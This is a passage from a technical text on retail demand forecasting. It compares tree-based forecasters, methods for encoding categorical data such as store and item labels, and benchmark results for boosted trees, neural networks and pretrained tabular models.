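Another remedy, available as an option in LightGBM, puts a linear formula in each leaf so that the forecast can continue along a line. *SETAR-Tree* (Godahewa, Webb and colleagues, 2022) introduces a tree designed specifically for forecasting. The tree splits on a past value of sales or a covariate, and each leaf fits a regression on the lags using rows from all series. Splitting stops when a statistical test finds no remaining curvature or when a split reduces the error by less than 3%. Across eight datasets, a forest of ten such trees ranked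 significantly ahead of LightGBM, XGBoost, CatBoost and the classical methods.

The retail results within that average are less favourable to the new tree. On a subset of M5 with 1,490 series from one department, LightGBM beat it on every measure, with a mean MASE of 1.13 against 1.44. The tree never split there, so it was just one linear regression for all series. Its best retail result came from Rossmann, a German drugstore chain, where the tree with covariates scored 0.459 and LightGBM 0.539. But those covariates included the daily number of customers, which a retailer does not know in advance. If the test used the recorded numbers, both models scored better than they could have in practice. The tree also took 1.5 seconds per prediction on this dataset. At that speed, forecasting the 6 million series of a chain with 300 stores would take 15 weeks on one processor, though a faster implementation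 could presumably shorten this considerably.

März and Rasul combine trees with classical models in a different way. In their Hyper-Trees, the trees do not forecast sales but supply the coefficients of a classical formula, for example:

$$\hat y_{t} = \theta_1(x_t)\,y_{t-1} + \theta_2(x_t)\,y_{t-2} + \dots + \theta_p(x_t)\,y_{t-p}$$

The coefficients $\theta$ depend on the features $x_t$, such as store type, week and promotion. Each coefficient comes from constant leaves and stays within the range seen in training, but the formula multiplies it by recent sales, so the forecast can rise above any past value. This probably explains why linear leaves added little. On the Rossmann data, switching them off lowered the average error of this version from 622 to 609.

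The table shows each model's error on three datasets, divided by the error of automatic exponential smoothing. A value below 1 means the model beat exponential smoothing. DeepAR is a neural network trained on the same data, and Chronos is a pretrained forecasting model.

| Model | Rossmann | M5 | M3, yearly series |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM with lags | 0.359 | 1.054 | 1.870 |
| Hyper-Tree, formula above | 0.358 | 1.120 | 1.839 |
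| Hyper-Tree, exponential smoothing | not tested | not tested | 1.204 |
| DeepAR | 0.383 | 0.934 | 2.741 |
| Chronos | 0.487 | 0.971 | 1.561 |

Trends dominate the yearly series from M3, another older competition. The Hyper-Tree based on exponential smoothing had about a third less error there than LightGBM, but plain exponential smoothing beat both. On the Rossmann data, which are rich in promotions and store attributes, the Hyper-Tree and ordinary LightGBM perform almost equally. On M5, LightGBM beats the Hyper-Tree, and DeepAR beats both. The M5 errors average at least 60 units per series, which is possible only for aggregated sales, so this comparison does not apply to single items in single stores.

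There is therefore little reason to replace standard boosted trees with these newer designs for short-range store orders. When sales are growing, a forecaster would do better to change the model's target first, which needs no new software and can be tested on past data in an afternoon. For totals and long horizons, where the trend matters most, exponential smoothing remains a sensible check on any tree model.

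## How trees and other models handle categorical data

The training row for strawberry yoghurt began with labels for the item, its brand, its category and the store. Most retail tables add the supplier, the region and the type of promotion. These labels have no natural order, so a tree cannot sensibly split stores by whether their number is above 12. Either the forecaster converts the labels into numbers beforehand, a step known as encoding, or the program groups them while it grows the trees. Januschowski and colleagues list built-in support for labels among the reasons boosted trees appealed to M5 contestants.

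The difficulty grows with cardinality, the number of different labels in a column, because more labels leave fewer rows for each. In M5 each item label has about 19,000 rows on average, which is plenty. A table of past promotions, with one row per campaign and product, has far fewer rows per label. Hernández (2026), in *When is simple target encoding optimal?*, estimates that about $(F_1+2F_2)/N$ of new rows will carry a label with at most one training row, where $N$ is the number of rows in the table, $F_1$ the number of labels that occur once and $F_2$ the number that occur twice. With 10,000 rows, 1,500 labels that occur once and 400 that occur twice, the share is 23%. It was 17 to 42% on the click logs and book data that Hernández examined. The formula assumes that new rows come from the same mix as old ones. Retailers keep changing their product range, so it probably underestimates the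 share for them.

### One-hot columns and integer codes

One-hot encoding creates a yes-or-no column for every label, so M5's items alone would need 3,049 columns, nearly all zeros. LightGBM can bundle such columns to save memory. The more serious problem is that each split separates only one label from the others.

Suppose four stores sell 12, 4, 11 and 5 pots a day on average and have equally many rows. The overall mean is 8, and the stores' squared differences from it sum to 50. Putting stores 1 and 3 in one leaf and stores 2 and 4 in the other removes 49 of the 50. A one-hot split can only separate one store from the rest, so the best it can do is isolate store 1 or store 2, which removes 21.3. With 1,000 stores, isolating one of them usually removes very little, so the tree either doesn't split on the store or needs many splits to use it. LightGBM's *Features* page warns that trees grown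 on one-hot columns with many categories tend to be unbalanced and need to be very deep.

One-hot encoding is less of a problem for linear models and neural networks, because they can learn a separate coefficient for each label. Zhu, Qiu and Fu (2024), in *Comparative Study on the Performance of Categorical Variable Encoders*, prove that for any model that begins with a weighted sum of its inputs, one-hot columns can reproduce the effect of any other encoding, though the model still has to estimate all those coefficients. They also compared 14 encoders on 28 datasets. For such models, one-hot encoding trailed the best encoder by an average of 0.7% on datasets where the column with the most labels had at least 100 rows per label, and by 8.8% on the others. For neural networks alone, the gap on those other datasets was 19%.

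The other simple option is to number the labels and treat the numbers as quantities. This takes one column, but it imposes a false order. With the four stores numbered 1 to 4, a threshold after store 1 removes 21.3 of the 50, a threshold after store 2 removes nothing, and one after store 3 removes 12. Further splits can eventually separate any set of stores, but they make the leaves smaller. Integer codes do better when the numbering is informative, for instance if a chain numbers its stores by region.

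### Native grouping

A tree could also choose freely which labels go left and which go right. There are $2^{k-1}-1$ ways to divide $k$ labels into two groups, which is about 563 trillion for 50 stores. At each split, LightGBM adds up the gradients and second derivatives of each store's rows to get $G_s$ and $H_s$, sorts the stores by $G_s/H_s$, and checks only the 49 cuts in the sorted list.

Walter Fisher showed in 1958 that this shortcut still finds the best grouping for squared error. Suppose the two leaves will predict $a$ and $b$, with $a<b$. A store with $n$ rows and mean sales $m$ adds $n(m-a)^2$ to the error in the first leaf and $n(m-b)^2$ in the second, apart from an amount that is the same in both. The first leaf is better exactly when $m$ lies below the midpoint $(a+b)/2$. The best grouping therefore separates the stores below some level from those above it, which is a cut in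 the sorted list. In the example the sorted means are 4, 5, 11 and 12, and the best cut, between 5 and 11, reduces the error by 49.

The same reasoning covers other losses in their quadratic approximation. A store adds $G_s w + \tfrac12 H_s w^2$ to the objective in a leaf with value $w$, and the lower leaf is better when

$$-\frac{G_s}{H_s} < \frac{a+b}{2}$$

so only the ratio matters. Zhu and colleagues point out that the order has to come from the rows in the node itself. A store near a stadium may be ordinary on most days and the best seller on match days, so its place in the list changes once the tree has split on match days. LightGBM sorts again at every split. XGBoost has offered the same method since version 1.6, according to Sigrist (2023), in *A Comparison of Machine Learning Methods for Data with High-Cardinality Categorical Variables*.

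Fisher's result guarantees the best split only for the training rows. Suppose 1,000 campaign codes have five rows each and no effect on sales. Their average sales still differ by chance. If the noise is normally distributed, sorting the codes by average sales and splitting the list in the middle reduces the squared error on the training rows by about 13%, but raises it by about 13% on new rows with the same codes. Splitting on a numeric column of pure noise gives a much smaller reduction in training error, because the column's order has no connection with sales.

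LightGBM has settings to limit such overfitting. One requires a minimum number of rows per group of labels. Another, `cat_smooth`, adds a constant to $H_s$ before the sort. For example, a store with 12 rows may have sold 15 units above forecast on average, and a store with 300 rows 10 above. A constant of 10 shrinks their ratios to 180/22 = 8.2 and 3,000/310 = 9.7, so the store with more rows now ranks higher.

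Native grouping also takes extra computation and memory. Prokhorenkova, Gusev and colleagues (2017) note in *CatBoost* that LightGBM has to calculate statistics for every label at every step and store which labels go to which side of each split. To limit this, it merges rare labels into one cluster, which loses some information.

### Target encoding

Target encoding replaces each label with the average of the target over its rows, pulled towards the overall mean:

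$$\hat x_s=\frac{n_s\,\bar y_s+m\,\bar y}{n_s+m}$$

Here $n_s$ is the number of rows for store $s$, $\bar y_s$ its mean sales, $\bar y$ the global mean and $m$ the prior weight. With a global mean of 5 and a prior weight of 10, a store with 3 rows averaging 20 is encoded as (60 + 50)/13 = 8.46. A store with 300 rows averaging 20 is encoded as 19.5, and a new store as 5. This single numeric column replaces thousands of one-hot columns, and a tree can group stores with similar sales by splitting on it.

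The encoding fixes the order of the stores once, before training, whereas native grouping sorts them again at every node. Two stores that both average 20 receive the same number, even if one sells mostly at weekends and the other on weekdays. Fixing the order may do little harm in practice. Zhu and colleagues cite experiments by Wright and König in which a random forest with the order fixed at the start did about as well as one that tried all groupings at every split.

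The prior weight need not be a guess. Classical statistics handles labels with random effects, which treat each store's deviation from the general pattern as a draw from a normal distribution with variance $\sigma_1^2$. If the day-to-day noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the model keeps this fraction of a store's observed deviation:

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma^2/n_s}=\frac{n_s}{n_s+\sigma^2/\sigma_1^2}$$

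This is target encoding with $m=\sigma^2/\sigma_1^2$. If the noise variance is ten times the variance between stores, $m$ is 10, and the store with three rows keeps 3/13 of its deviation of 15, so its estimate is again 8.46. The method estimates both variances from the data, so a column whose labels hardly matter automatically gets a large $m$.

On 24 real features, all with yes-or-no targets, Hernández found that different ways of fitting the prior changed the log loss, a score for probability forecasts, by less than 0.01 per row. Fixing the prior's weight at the common default of 20 raised the log loss by more on sparse click data. The usual theory also assumes that a label's average target does not depend on how often the label occurs, but a test rejected this for 21 of 23 features. Hernández therefore recommends giving unseen labels the average of the labels seen once instead of the global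 mean. In retail, this would mean encoding a new item by the average of other items with little history, since best-sellers inflate the global mean.

### How target encoding leaks, and ordered statistics

Target encoding builds a column from sales and then uses it to predict sales. Suppose each campaign code occurs once, the global mean is 5 and the smoothing weight $m$ is 10. A campaign that sold 20 gets (20 + 50)/11 = 6.36, and one that sold 2 gets 4.73. In the training table the column ranks the campaigns exactly by their sales, so the trees rely on it heavily. Every future campaign has a new code and gets 5, so the column is useless for forecasting. Prokhorenkova and colleagues give an extreme example in which every row has its own category and the target is a coin flip. A single split then classifies every training row correctly but only half of the new ones.

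When a category is encoded by its average sales, leaving each row's own sales out of the average still leaks them into the feature. Suppose a table has one store and four days with sales of 2, 3, 10 and 12. The averages of the other three days are 8.33, 8, 5.67 and 5. The store label is the same in every row, so it carries no information, yet a threshold at 6.8 on these averages separates the two good days from the two poor ones.

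Cross-fitting works better. It divides the rows into, say, five parts and encodes each part with averages from the other four, so rows in the same part with the same label receive the same number. *TabPrep* (2026), a set of automatic feature generators for tables, encodes labels this way.

CatBoost uses ordered statistics instead. It shuffles the training rows and encodes each row only from rows that come earlier in the shuffled order. Suppose the store's four days come up in the order 10, 2, 12, 3, with a global mean of 5 and a prior weight of 1:

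| Place in the order | Sales | Earlier sales | Encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | none | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | (10 + 5)/2 = 7.5 |
| 3 | 12 | 10, 2 | (12 + 5)/3 = 5.67 |
| 4 | 3 | 10, 2, 12 | (24 + 5)/4 = 7.25 |
| New row | unknown | all four | (27 + 5)/5 = 6.4 |

CatBoost leaves a row's own sales out of its encoding, and it uses every row both to train the trees and to compute averages. Rows early in the order have noisy encodings because they have little history, so CatBoost draws several random orders and switches between them from tree to tree. When Prokhorenkova and colleagues replaced this encoding with others on eight classification datasets, log loss rose by 1 to 57% with smoothed averages over all rows, by 2 to 27% with averages that left out the row itself, and by 1 to 8% with averages computed on a separate part of the data.

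CatBoost also combines labels as a tree grows, for example store with promotion type, and encodes each combination. Allowing pairs of labels cut the log loss by 1.9% on average and by 11.3% on one dataset. However, combining labels quickly reduces the number of rows for each one, since 300 stores and 20 promotion types make 6,000 combinations.

With sales data, a random order can give a January row an average that includes sales from the following November, which were not yet known. CatBoost has an option to keep the rows in their original order, so that in a table sorted by date each average uses only earlier rows. Even then, an average can include days after the date the forecast is made, so it is safer to stop it at that date, as with lag features. An item's mean sales in a store over the last 28 days is in effect already a target encoding of that item-store pair, restricted to recent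 rows.

### Embeddings

Neural networks usually turn labels into embeddings, which are short vectors of learned numbers. The network keeps a table with one row per label, initially filled with random numbers, and looks up a label's row whenever it occurs, for example the row for store 17. Training adjusts that row along with the weights of the later layers to reduce the forecast error. Stores that respond similarly to weekdays and promotions tend to end up with similar vectors. The lookup is equivalent to multiplying a one-hot vector by the table.

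Guo and Berkhahn (2016), in *Entity Embeddings of Categorical Variables*, used the method to forecast Rossmann's daily sales and came third in a public contest. Their later experiments used seven inputs, all treated as categories: store, weekday, day, month, year, promotion and German state. Each of the 1,115 stores was represented by a vector of ten numbers, and the vectors for all seven inputs had 41 numbers in total. One-hot encoding needs 1,182 inputs for the same data. If the first layer has 1,000 units, it has about 1.18 million weights with one-hot encoding and 41,000 with embeddings, which need about 12,000 more weights for the embedding tables.

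Guo and Berkhahn trained on 200,000 rows and tested on the latest tenth of the data. They also took the finished vectors out of the network and gave them to other models as ordinary numeric columns. The table shows the mean absolute percentage error:

| Model | Without embeddings | With embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 15.8% | 10.8% |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 15.2% | 11.5% |
| Neural network | 10.1% | 9.3% |

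The tree models without embeddings used integer codes, the weakest encoding for trees, and none of the models had past sales or any other engineered features. The experiment therefore shows that embeddings are much better than arbitrary numbers, but not that they beat target encoding or lag features.

Embeddings also need many rows per label. Guo and Berkhahn had about 180 rows per store, while Sigrist used a smaller Rossmann table with about 30. On the smaller table, a neural network with embeddings had a squared error of 0.0516, four times that of LightGBM with integer codes. Differences in network design and data preparation may explain part of the reversal.

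### What the encoder benchmarks show

*Regularized target encoding outperforms traditional methods in supervised machine learning* (Pargent, Pfisterer and colleagues, 2021) is an early benchmark of methods for columns with many labels. It combined seven types of encoding with five learning methods on 24 datasets. In each dataset, the column with the most labels had between 14 and 30,114. Random-effects target encoding with five-fold cross-fitting ranked first for four of the five learning methods, including boosted trees. Integer codes did poorly with boosted trees. The random forest's own treatment of labels ranked 11th of 12, but the program used sorts the labels only once, before growing the trees. On the two datasets with the most labels, target encoding without cross-fitting overfitted severely.

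Matteucci, Arzamasov and Böhm (2023) got less clear-cut results in a later study, *A benchmark of categorical encoders for binary classification*, which tested 32 encoder configurations on 50 datasets. The ranking of encoders changed with the model, the score, the tuning and the method of averaging over datasets. They also found that studies with up to 25 datasets may not replicate. According to Hernández, their recommendations include one-hot encoding and differ from those of Pargent and colleagues.

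For tree models, Zhu and colleagues found that target encoders came within about 1% of the best encoder when labels had at least 100 rows on average, but generally performed poorly below that. This seems to contradict Pargent and colleagues, who found that target encoding helped most in columns with many labels. Leakage probably explains the difference, since the five target encoders in the 2024 study apparently did not use cross-fitting.

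Sigrist tested native handling on eight datasets, using squared error and five random folds. Three of them are shown here, with the average rank among seven methods. The imports data have 5,000 commodity codes, and the film data have 38,000 directors.

| Method | Rossmann | Imports | Film scores | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, integer codes | 0.0124 | 4.56 | 1.05 | 5.57 |
| LightGBM, native grouping | 0.0063 | 1.26 | 0.95 | 2.71 |
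| CatBoost, ordered statistics | 0.0100 | 2.15 | 0.92 | 2.86 |
| Boosted trees plus random effects | 0.0088 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 2.14 |
| Neural network with embeddings | 0.0516 | 3.35 | 1.26 | 6.43 |

Native grouping beat integer codes on seven of the eight datasets, though the difference on one of them was negligible. On the Rossmann stores, it halved the error. These results contradict LightGBM's documentation, which says that treating a column with many labels as numeric often works best. The combination of boosted trees and random effects had the best average rank, but Sigrist developed that method, and it did worse than plain native grouping on the Rossmann stores.

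Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable versus Learned Encoders for High-Cardinality Fraud Detection*, tested five encodings with the same LightGBM model, and CatBoost separately, on 590,540 card transactions with up to 13,553 labels per column. Their main score, the AUC, is the probability that the model ranks a random fraud above a random honest payment. Embeddings as inputs to LightGBM scored 0.961, CatBoost 0.960, target encoding 0.957 and one-hot columns 0.952. The first two are statistically tied. On a second score that focuses on the rare frauds, CatBoost led clearly, with 0.822 against 0.793 for embeddings. When the model used only one label column at a time, embeddings did worse than target encoding on all eight columns, so their advantage came from combinations of labels.

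All these benchmarks used random test rows, which may overstate the accuracy of encodings built from the target. *Leakage-Safe and Scheduler-Aware Machine Learning for Grid Job Runtime Prediction* (2026) instead kept its data in time order to predict the run times of computing jobs labelled by user, group and program. CatBoost with native handling explained 24% of the variance in run times, and the best conventional model, boosted trees with target encoding, explained 11%. The study tuned CatBoost, so the encoding may not account for the whole gap.

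The evidence favours native handling over integer codes and one-hot columns when there are many labels. Its advantage over well-built target encoding is smaller and varies with the data. The choice probably matters less in a sales table with good lag features than in these benchmarks, because the lags already contain most of the information about sales levels that a store or item label provides. It is sensible to start with native handling for stores, brands and categories, and to test it against target encoding calculated only from earlier dates.

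### Item labels and new products

The item label needs more caution than the others. A split on it can reproduce any split on brand, pack size or category, for example by putting all of brand A's items on one side. Without smoothing, the best item split therefore always has at least as large a training gain as the best split on those features, and usually a larger one, because it can also fit chance differences between items. The trees then learn that 40 particular yoghurts sell well instead of learning that brand A sells well.

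For items with a long history this does little harm. But when the chain launches a new brand A yoghurt, LightGBM treats its item label as missing because the label was not in the training data. The yoghurt then follows the default branch at every split on the item label, whatever items that branch was fitted to. The model may also lack splits that could have used the yoghurt's brand and size, because it split on the item label instead. Embeddings have the same weakness, since a new item has no trained vector.

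Existing products can also get new labels. If a supplier shrinks a pot from 150 to 140 grams and gives it a new code, the model treats it as a new item, despite having learned from its sales history under the old code, unless someone links the two codes.

The simplest remedy is to leave out the item label and describe each item by attributes that new items share, such as brand, size, category and price level, along with lag features for its recent sales. In a 2026 test by Iyer and Dabbeeru, LightGBM's scaled error rose by up to 0.311 on items kept out of training, but by at most 0.061 when the model had no item label. A forecaster who wants to keep the label for established items can blank it out in a random share of the training rows. The trees then learn to forecast items in those rows from their attributes alone, and the branch for missing labels is fitted to a representative sample of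 the product range.

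## Experiments on tables of mixed data: trees against neural networks

A sales table contains mixed data, since each column describes something different, such as a price, a weekday or a brand. Researchers have compared trees and neural networks on hundreds of such tables from insurance, medicine, housing and other fields. Each model gets the same data and comparable tuning, so the differences in accuracy come mostly from the models. Trees were usually more accurate until about 2024. Since then, neural networks pretrained on artificial tables have overtaken them on small and medium tables. The results are closer on large tables and tables split by time, which are most like sales data.

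### The 2022 benchmark

Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, collected 45 datasets of mixed column types. Each has at least four columns, and all but one have at least 3,000 rows. They dropped tables on which a linear model did almost as well as a neural network and boosted trees, because strong models are hard to tell apart on such tables. They also cut training sets to 10,000 rows, removed missing values and categorical columns with more than 20 categories, and left out time series. Larger training sets, missing values, columns with many categories and time series are all normal in sales data.

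The tree models were a random forest and two boosted-tree programs, one of them XGBoost. The simplest of the four neural networks was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which passes the columns through several layers of weighted sums, each followed by a non-linear function. A ResNet adds connections that skip layers. FT-Transformer and SAINT use attention, which computes from the data how much weight to give each column and, in SAINT, each row as well.

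Grinsztajn and colleagues tried about 400 settings of each model on each dataset, starting with the defaults and choosing the rest at random. To test whether more tuning would help the networks catch up, they took the setting that did best on validation rows after 1 trial, 2 trials and so on, and scored it on test rows. They repeated this for 15 random orders of the trials. The tree models were ahead on average after any number of trials, and each trial of a network generally took longer. The gap was narrower on tables with only numeric columns, but most of it remained, so categorical columns were not the networks' main weakness.

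### Why the trees won

Grinsztajn and colleagues then altered the data to see what would change the gap, using classification tables with only numeric columns. In one experiment they smoothed the training targets, replacing each with a weighted average of the targets of similar rows, which removes sharp jumps. They left the test targets unchanged. Even light smoothing markedly reduced the accuracy of the tree models but barely affected the networks. The trees had evidently learned real jumps that the networks had missed. Sales also jump, for example when a price drops from £1.00 to 99p or on the day before Christmas, and a tree can represent each jump with one or two splits.

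Another experiment tested the effect of removing or adding useless columns. Removing the least important half of the columns hardly changed the accuracy of boosted trees, and a model trained on only the removed columns did poorly, so most of those columns carried little information. Without them, the ResNet came closer to the trees' accuracy. Adding columns of random noise widened the gap again.

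The last experiment rotated the tables, and a small example shows why this matters. Suppose an item sells 12 pots a day at a reduced price and 6 at the full price, whatever the weekday. Code the reduced price as $p=-1$ and the full price as $p=1$, and number the days from $d=-3$ (Monday) to $d=3$ (Sunday). With one row for each of the 14 combinations, a single split on price removes all the squared error. Rotating the table by 45 degrees replaces the two columns with mixtures of them:

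$$u=\frac{d+p}{\sqrt2}\qquad v=\frac{d-p}{\sqrt2}$$

No information is lost, since $p=(u-v)/\sqrt2$. But an ordinary tree splits on one column at a time, and neither $u$ nor $v$ alone separates the two prices. The best single split now removes only a sixth of the squared error, and the tree needs a staircase of splits to follow the diagonal border between the prices.

The rotation makes no difference to an MLP. Its first layer computes weighted sums $Wx$ of the columns $x$, and for any rotation matrix $R$:

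$$Wx=(WR^\top)(Rx)$$

The network can therefore compute the same sums from the rotated columns with the weights $WR^\top$. In the example, weights of $1/\sqrt2$ on $u$ and $-1/\sqrt2$ on $v$ give back the price. If the random starting weights have no preferred direction, training on rotated columns produces equally good networks. A method with this property is called rotationally invariant.

When Grinsztajn and colleagues randomly rotated their tables, the ResNet's accuracy stayed the same, but the other models lost so much accuracy that the networks outperformed the trees. This invariance to rotation is a disadvantage on ordinary tables. A ResNet has no built-in reason to treat price as more meaningful than any mixture of price and weekday, so it has to learn this from the data. Andrew Ng proved in 2004 that, in the worst case, the number of training rows a rotationally invariant method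 needs grows at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant columns. Trees avoid this problem because people usually choose columns that mean something on their own.

Neural networks can also avoid treating numeric columns as interchangeable with their mixtures by first converting each column separately into a short vector. Several of the stronger networks of recent years do this.

### How often the choice matters

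McElfresh, Khandagale and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Neural Nets Outperform Boosted Trees on Tabular Data?*, ran 19 methods on 176 classification tables with between 32 and about a million rows. They tried up to 30 settings of each method on each table. On 98 tables that caused few memory or time problems, CatBoost had the best average rank at 5.5, followed by TabPFN, a pretrained network, at 5.9. XGBoost averaged 6.9, ResNet 7.7 and LightGBM 8.5. But nearly every method came first on at least one table and last on another.

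McElfresh and colleagues also compared two options for a forecaster with a limited budget: trying both boosted trees and neural networks with their default settings, or tuning CatBoost alone with 30 random trials. On about a third of the tables, tuning CatBoost improved the result more than choosing between trees and networks did. Simple methods, such as logistic regression or a random forest, were also among the best on many tables. They therefore recommend starting with simple methods and then lightly tuning CatBoost.

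Boosted trees did best relative to the networks on tables with many rows, many rows per column, and irregular columns, meaning columns whose distributions are skewed or include extreme values. XGBoost came first on the seven largest tables. A global sales table has all three properties. With 100 columns, the 58.3 million rows of M5 would give 583,000 rows per column, and its lag features combine many zeros with a few very large values. However, the correlation between the logarithm of the number of rows and LightGBM's relative error was only about −0.3, so table size alone predicts little. The study also had no tables with a numeric target.

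### Pretrained tabular models

TabPFN's second place was surprising because the version of that time could use only 3,000 training rows, which McElfresh and colleagues drew at random from larger tables. Models of this kind are trained in advance on a very large number of artificial tables. In each table, the network learns to predict the hidden targets of some rows from the other rows. For a new table with labelled rows $D$ and a new row $x$, it then computes an approximate probability distribution of the target:

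$$f_\theta(D,x)\approx p(y\mid x,D)$$

The parameters $\theta$ stay fixed, so the model needs no training or tuning on the new table. It takes the labelled rows as input and predicts in a single pass.

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is the main benchmark for these models. It has 51 tables, chosen from 1,053 candidates, with training sets of 500 to 100,000 rows. By 2025, tuned neural networks such as RealMLP and TabM matched or beat boosted trees, as did pretrained models on small tables.

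The ranking uses Elo scores, as in chess. A method that leads another by $\Delta$ points should win a share $1/(1+10^{-\Delta/400})$ of their comparisons. Improvability is the average percentage by which a method's error would fall if it matched the best method on every table. In September 2026, the company Prior Labs published the following results with its newest model in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026). A tuned ensemble combines several tuned versions of the same model, and AutoGluon is a program that combines models of different types, including pretrained ones. Times are in seconds per 1,000 rows on a computer with 24 processor cores and one graphics processor.

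| Model | Elo, all 51 tables | Improvability, 13 tables with numeric targets | Time to fit | Time to predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1866 | 1.4% | 1.8 | 0.44 |
| TabFM (Google) | 1780 | 2.8% | 17.1 | 7.00 |
| AutoGluon 1.6, four-hour limit | 1737 | 2.6% | 11.6 | 0.61 |
| RealMLP, tuned ensemble | 1474 | 6.1% | 2,951 | 11.97 |
| LightGBM, tuned ensemble | 1404 | 9.4% | 417 | 2.64 |
| CatBoost, tuned ensemble | 1394 | 9.0% | 1,346 | 0.34 |
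| CatBoost, default settings | 1355 | 10.6% | 5.9 | 0.02 |
| LightGBM, default settings | 1178 | 12.4% | 2.0 | 0.14 |

TabPFN-3.5's lead of 462 points over LightGBM means it should win about 93% of comparisons. On the tables with numeric targets, its error is roughly 8% lower than the LightGBM ensemble's. Tuning and combining LightGBM models closes only about a quarter of the gap between default LightGBM and TabPFN-3.5.

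An October ranking by another team, in *Thinking in Depth* (2026), excludes TabPFN-3.5 but shows a similar gap. The best pretrained model, TabFM, had an Elo score of 1883, while the tuned ensembles of RealMLP, TabM, LightGBM and CatBoost scored between 1468 and 1558. Elo scores depend on which methods are included, so scores from the two rankings are not comparable.

Boosted trees no longer compete for first place on tables of this size, and the ranking among the pretrained models changes quickly. In November 2026, *Mitra-v2* (Kong, 2026) reported that Amazon's new model led the single models on TabArena. In the same month, *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026) introduced a model that ranks first on eight benchmarks.

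### Limits on size and speed

Table size used to be the main obstacle for pretrained models. *TabFM* (2026) explains that attention between all cells of a table with $T$ rows and $H$ columns takes work proportional to $T^2H^2$, which long limited such networks to fewer than 1,000 rows. Newer designs avoid comparing every cell with every other one. The first TabPFN accepted 1,000 rows and 100 columns, while TabPFN-3.5 accepts a million rows and 6,000 columns. The larger NVIDIA models handle up to 150 million cells on one graphics processor, such as 1.5 million rows with 100 columns.

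The M5 table would have 5.8 billion cells, about 39 times as many. LightGBM can train on the whole table. A forecaster could give TabPFN-3.5 a million of the 58.3 million rows (1.7%), or about 33 days for each item in each store. The general benchmarks do not test whether a sample of that size is enough.

Input columns with many labels are less of a problem than they were for earlier pretrained models. Prior Labs changed how TabPFN-3.5 represents numbers so that it can better distinguish the integer codes of these labels, and added more such columns to the artificial training tables. TabFM cannot predict a target with more than ten classes, but this limit does not affect sales, which are numeric.

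The pretrained models predict more slowly than trees. On TabArena's 15 largest tables, TabPFN-3.5 took 0.40 seconds per 1,000 predictions, TabFM 13.1 seconds and CatBoost with default settings 0.01 seconds. At these rates, next-day forecasts for the 6 million item-store pairs of a medium-sized chain would take 40 minutes with TabPFN-3.5, 22 hours with TabFM and 1 minute with CatBoost. Forecasting 28 days ahead with TabPFN-3.5 would take almost 19 hours on one machine. More training rows would slow the pretrained models further, because they use those rows again for every prediction. A tree model's prediction time depends only on the number and depth of its trees.

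According to *TabPFN-2.5* (2025), software from Prior Labs can convert the earlier TabPFN-2.5 into a small MLP or an ensemble of trees that predicts much faster and keeps most of the accuracy. A company can test the free version of TabPFN-3.5 on its own data, but it needs a paid licence to use the forecasts for commercial decisions.

Similar trade-offs appear outside retail. *TabBioMed* (Ioannidis, 2026) compared 23 models on 94 biomedical tables. Pretrained models were the most accurate group overall, but trees and tuned MLPs often did better when prediction time or training resources were limited.

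### Industrial tables split by time

TabArena, like most benchmarks, assigns rows to training and test sets at random. *TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues, 2024) checked 100 datasets from earlier benchmarks and found that 11 leaked information about the target. Another 53 came from data collected over time and could have drifted, but only 15 had the dates needed for a split by time. The leaking datasets include the bike-rental table, which was the 2022 benchmark's closest example of demand forecasting.

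They therefore assembled eight industrial datasets with dates, four from public contests and four from the live systems of a large technology company, including datasets for predicting grocery delivery times and restaurant cooking times. The datasets have between 98 and 1,026 columns, many of them engineered features, whereas the median in the older benchmarks was between 10 and 23. Each model trained on earlier rows and predicted later ones. The table shows average ranks over all eight datasets and root mean squared errors on three of them. MLP-PLR is an MLP that first converts each numeric column into a vector, and ModernNCA is a network that looks up similar training rows.

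| Model | Average rank | Delivery time | Cooking time | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP-PLR, ensemble | 2.4 | 0.552 | 0.481 | 1.495 |
| XGBoost | 2.9 | 0.547 | 0.482 | 1.467 |
| LightGBM | 3.1 | 0.547 | 0.483 | 1.463 |
| CatBoost | 3.4 | 0.547 | 0.482 | 1.469 |
| MLP-PLR, single | 3.8 | 0.553 | 0.481 | 1.518 |
| ModernNCA | 5.6 | 0.550 | 0.483 | 1.506 |
| Random forest | 7.8 | 0.596 | 0.488 | 1.584 |
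| Linear model | 8.8 | 0.558 | 0.488 | 1.768 |

Boosted trees had the best score on three of the eight datasets, and ensembles of neural networks on the other five. The differences were small. On the cooking-time dataset, even the linear model's error was only 1.6% above the best. More elaborate networks such as ModernNCA had beaten boosted trees on older benchmarks but fell behind here. One likely reason is that looking up similar past rows works less well when the data drift.

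Rubachev and colleagues also compared random and time-based splits of the same datasets, keeping the training and test sizes fixed. Under time-based splits, XGBoost's lead over the MLPs shrank, and the ranking of the models changed on some datasets. They suspect that trees benefit more from information that leaks through a random split.

Suppose a hot Saturday doubles yoghurt sales in all 300 stores of a chain. A random train-test split might put 240 of that day's rows in the training set and 60 in the test set. If a column counts the days, the trees can isolate that Saturday with two splits and predict sales in the other 60 stores well. In a real forecast for next Saturday, the trees have no rows from that day to learn from. Random train-test splits also hide the trees' inability to forecast above the range of the training data, because the test rows come from the same period as the training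 rows.

Boosted trees did score more consistently from run to run. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) repeats the TabReD tests and reports the standard deviation of scores between runs, which on house prices was 0.0004 for XGBoost, 0.0043 for MLP-PLR and 0.0089 for ModernNCA. A company that retrains every week may therefore see smaller changes in its forecasts with trees, although a stable overall score does not guarantee stable forecasts for each item.

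*Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to 142 tables with up to a million training rows. It split each table into training and test data to match how the model would be used. For instance, a model that looks for fraud in last year's payments can be tested on random rows, but one that blocks new payments needs to be tested on later rows. Some tables have grouped splits, in which the test rows come from a hospital or country that is absent from the training data. The closest retail equivalent is forecasting for a new store.

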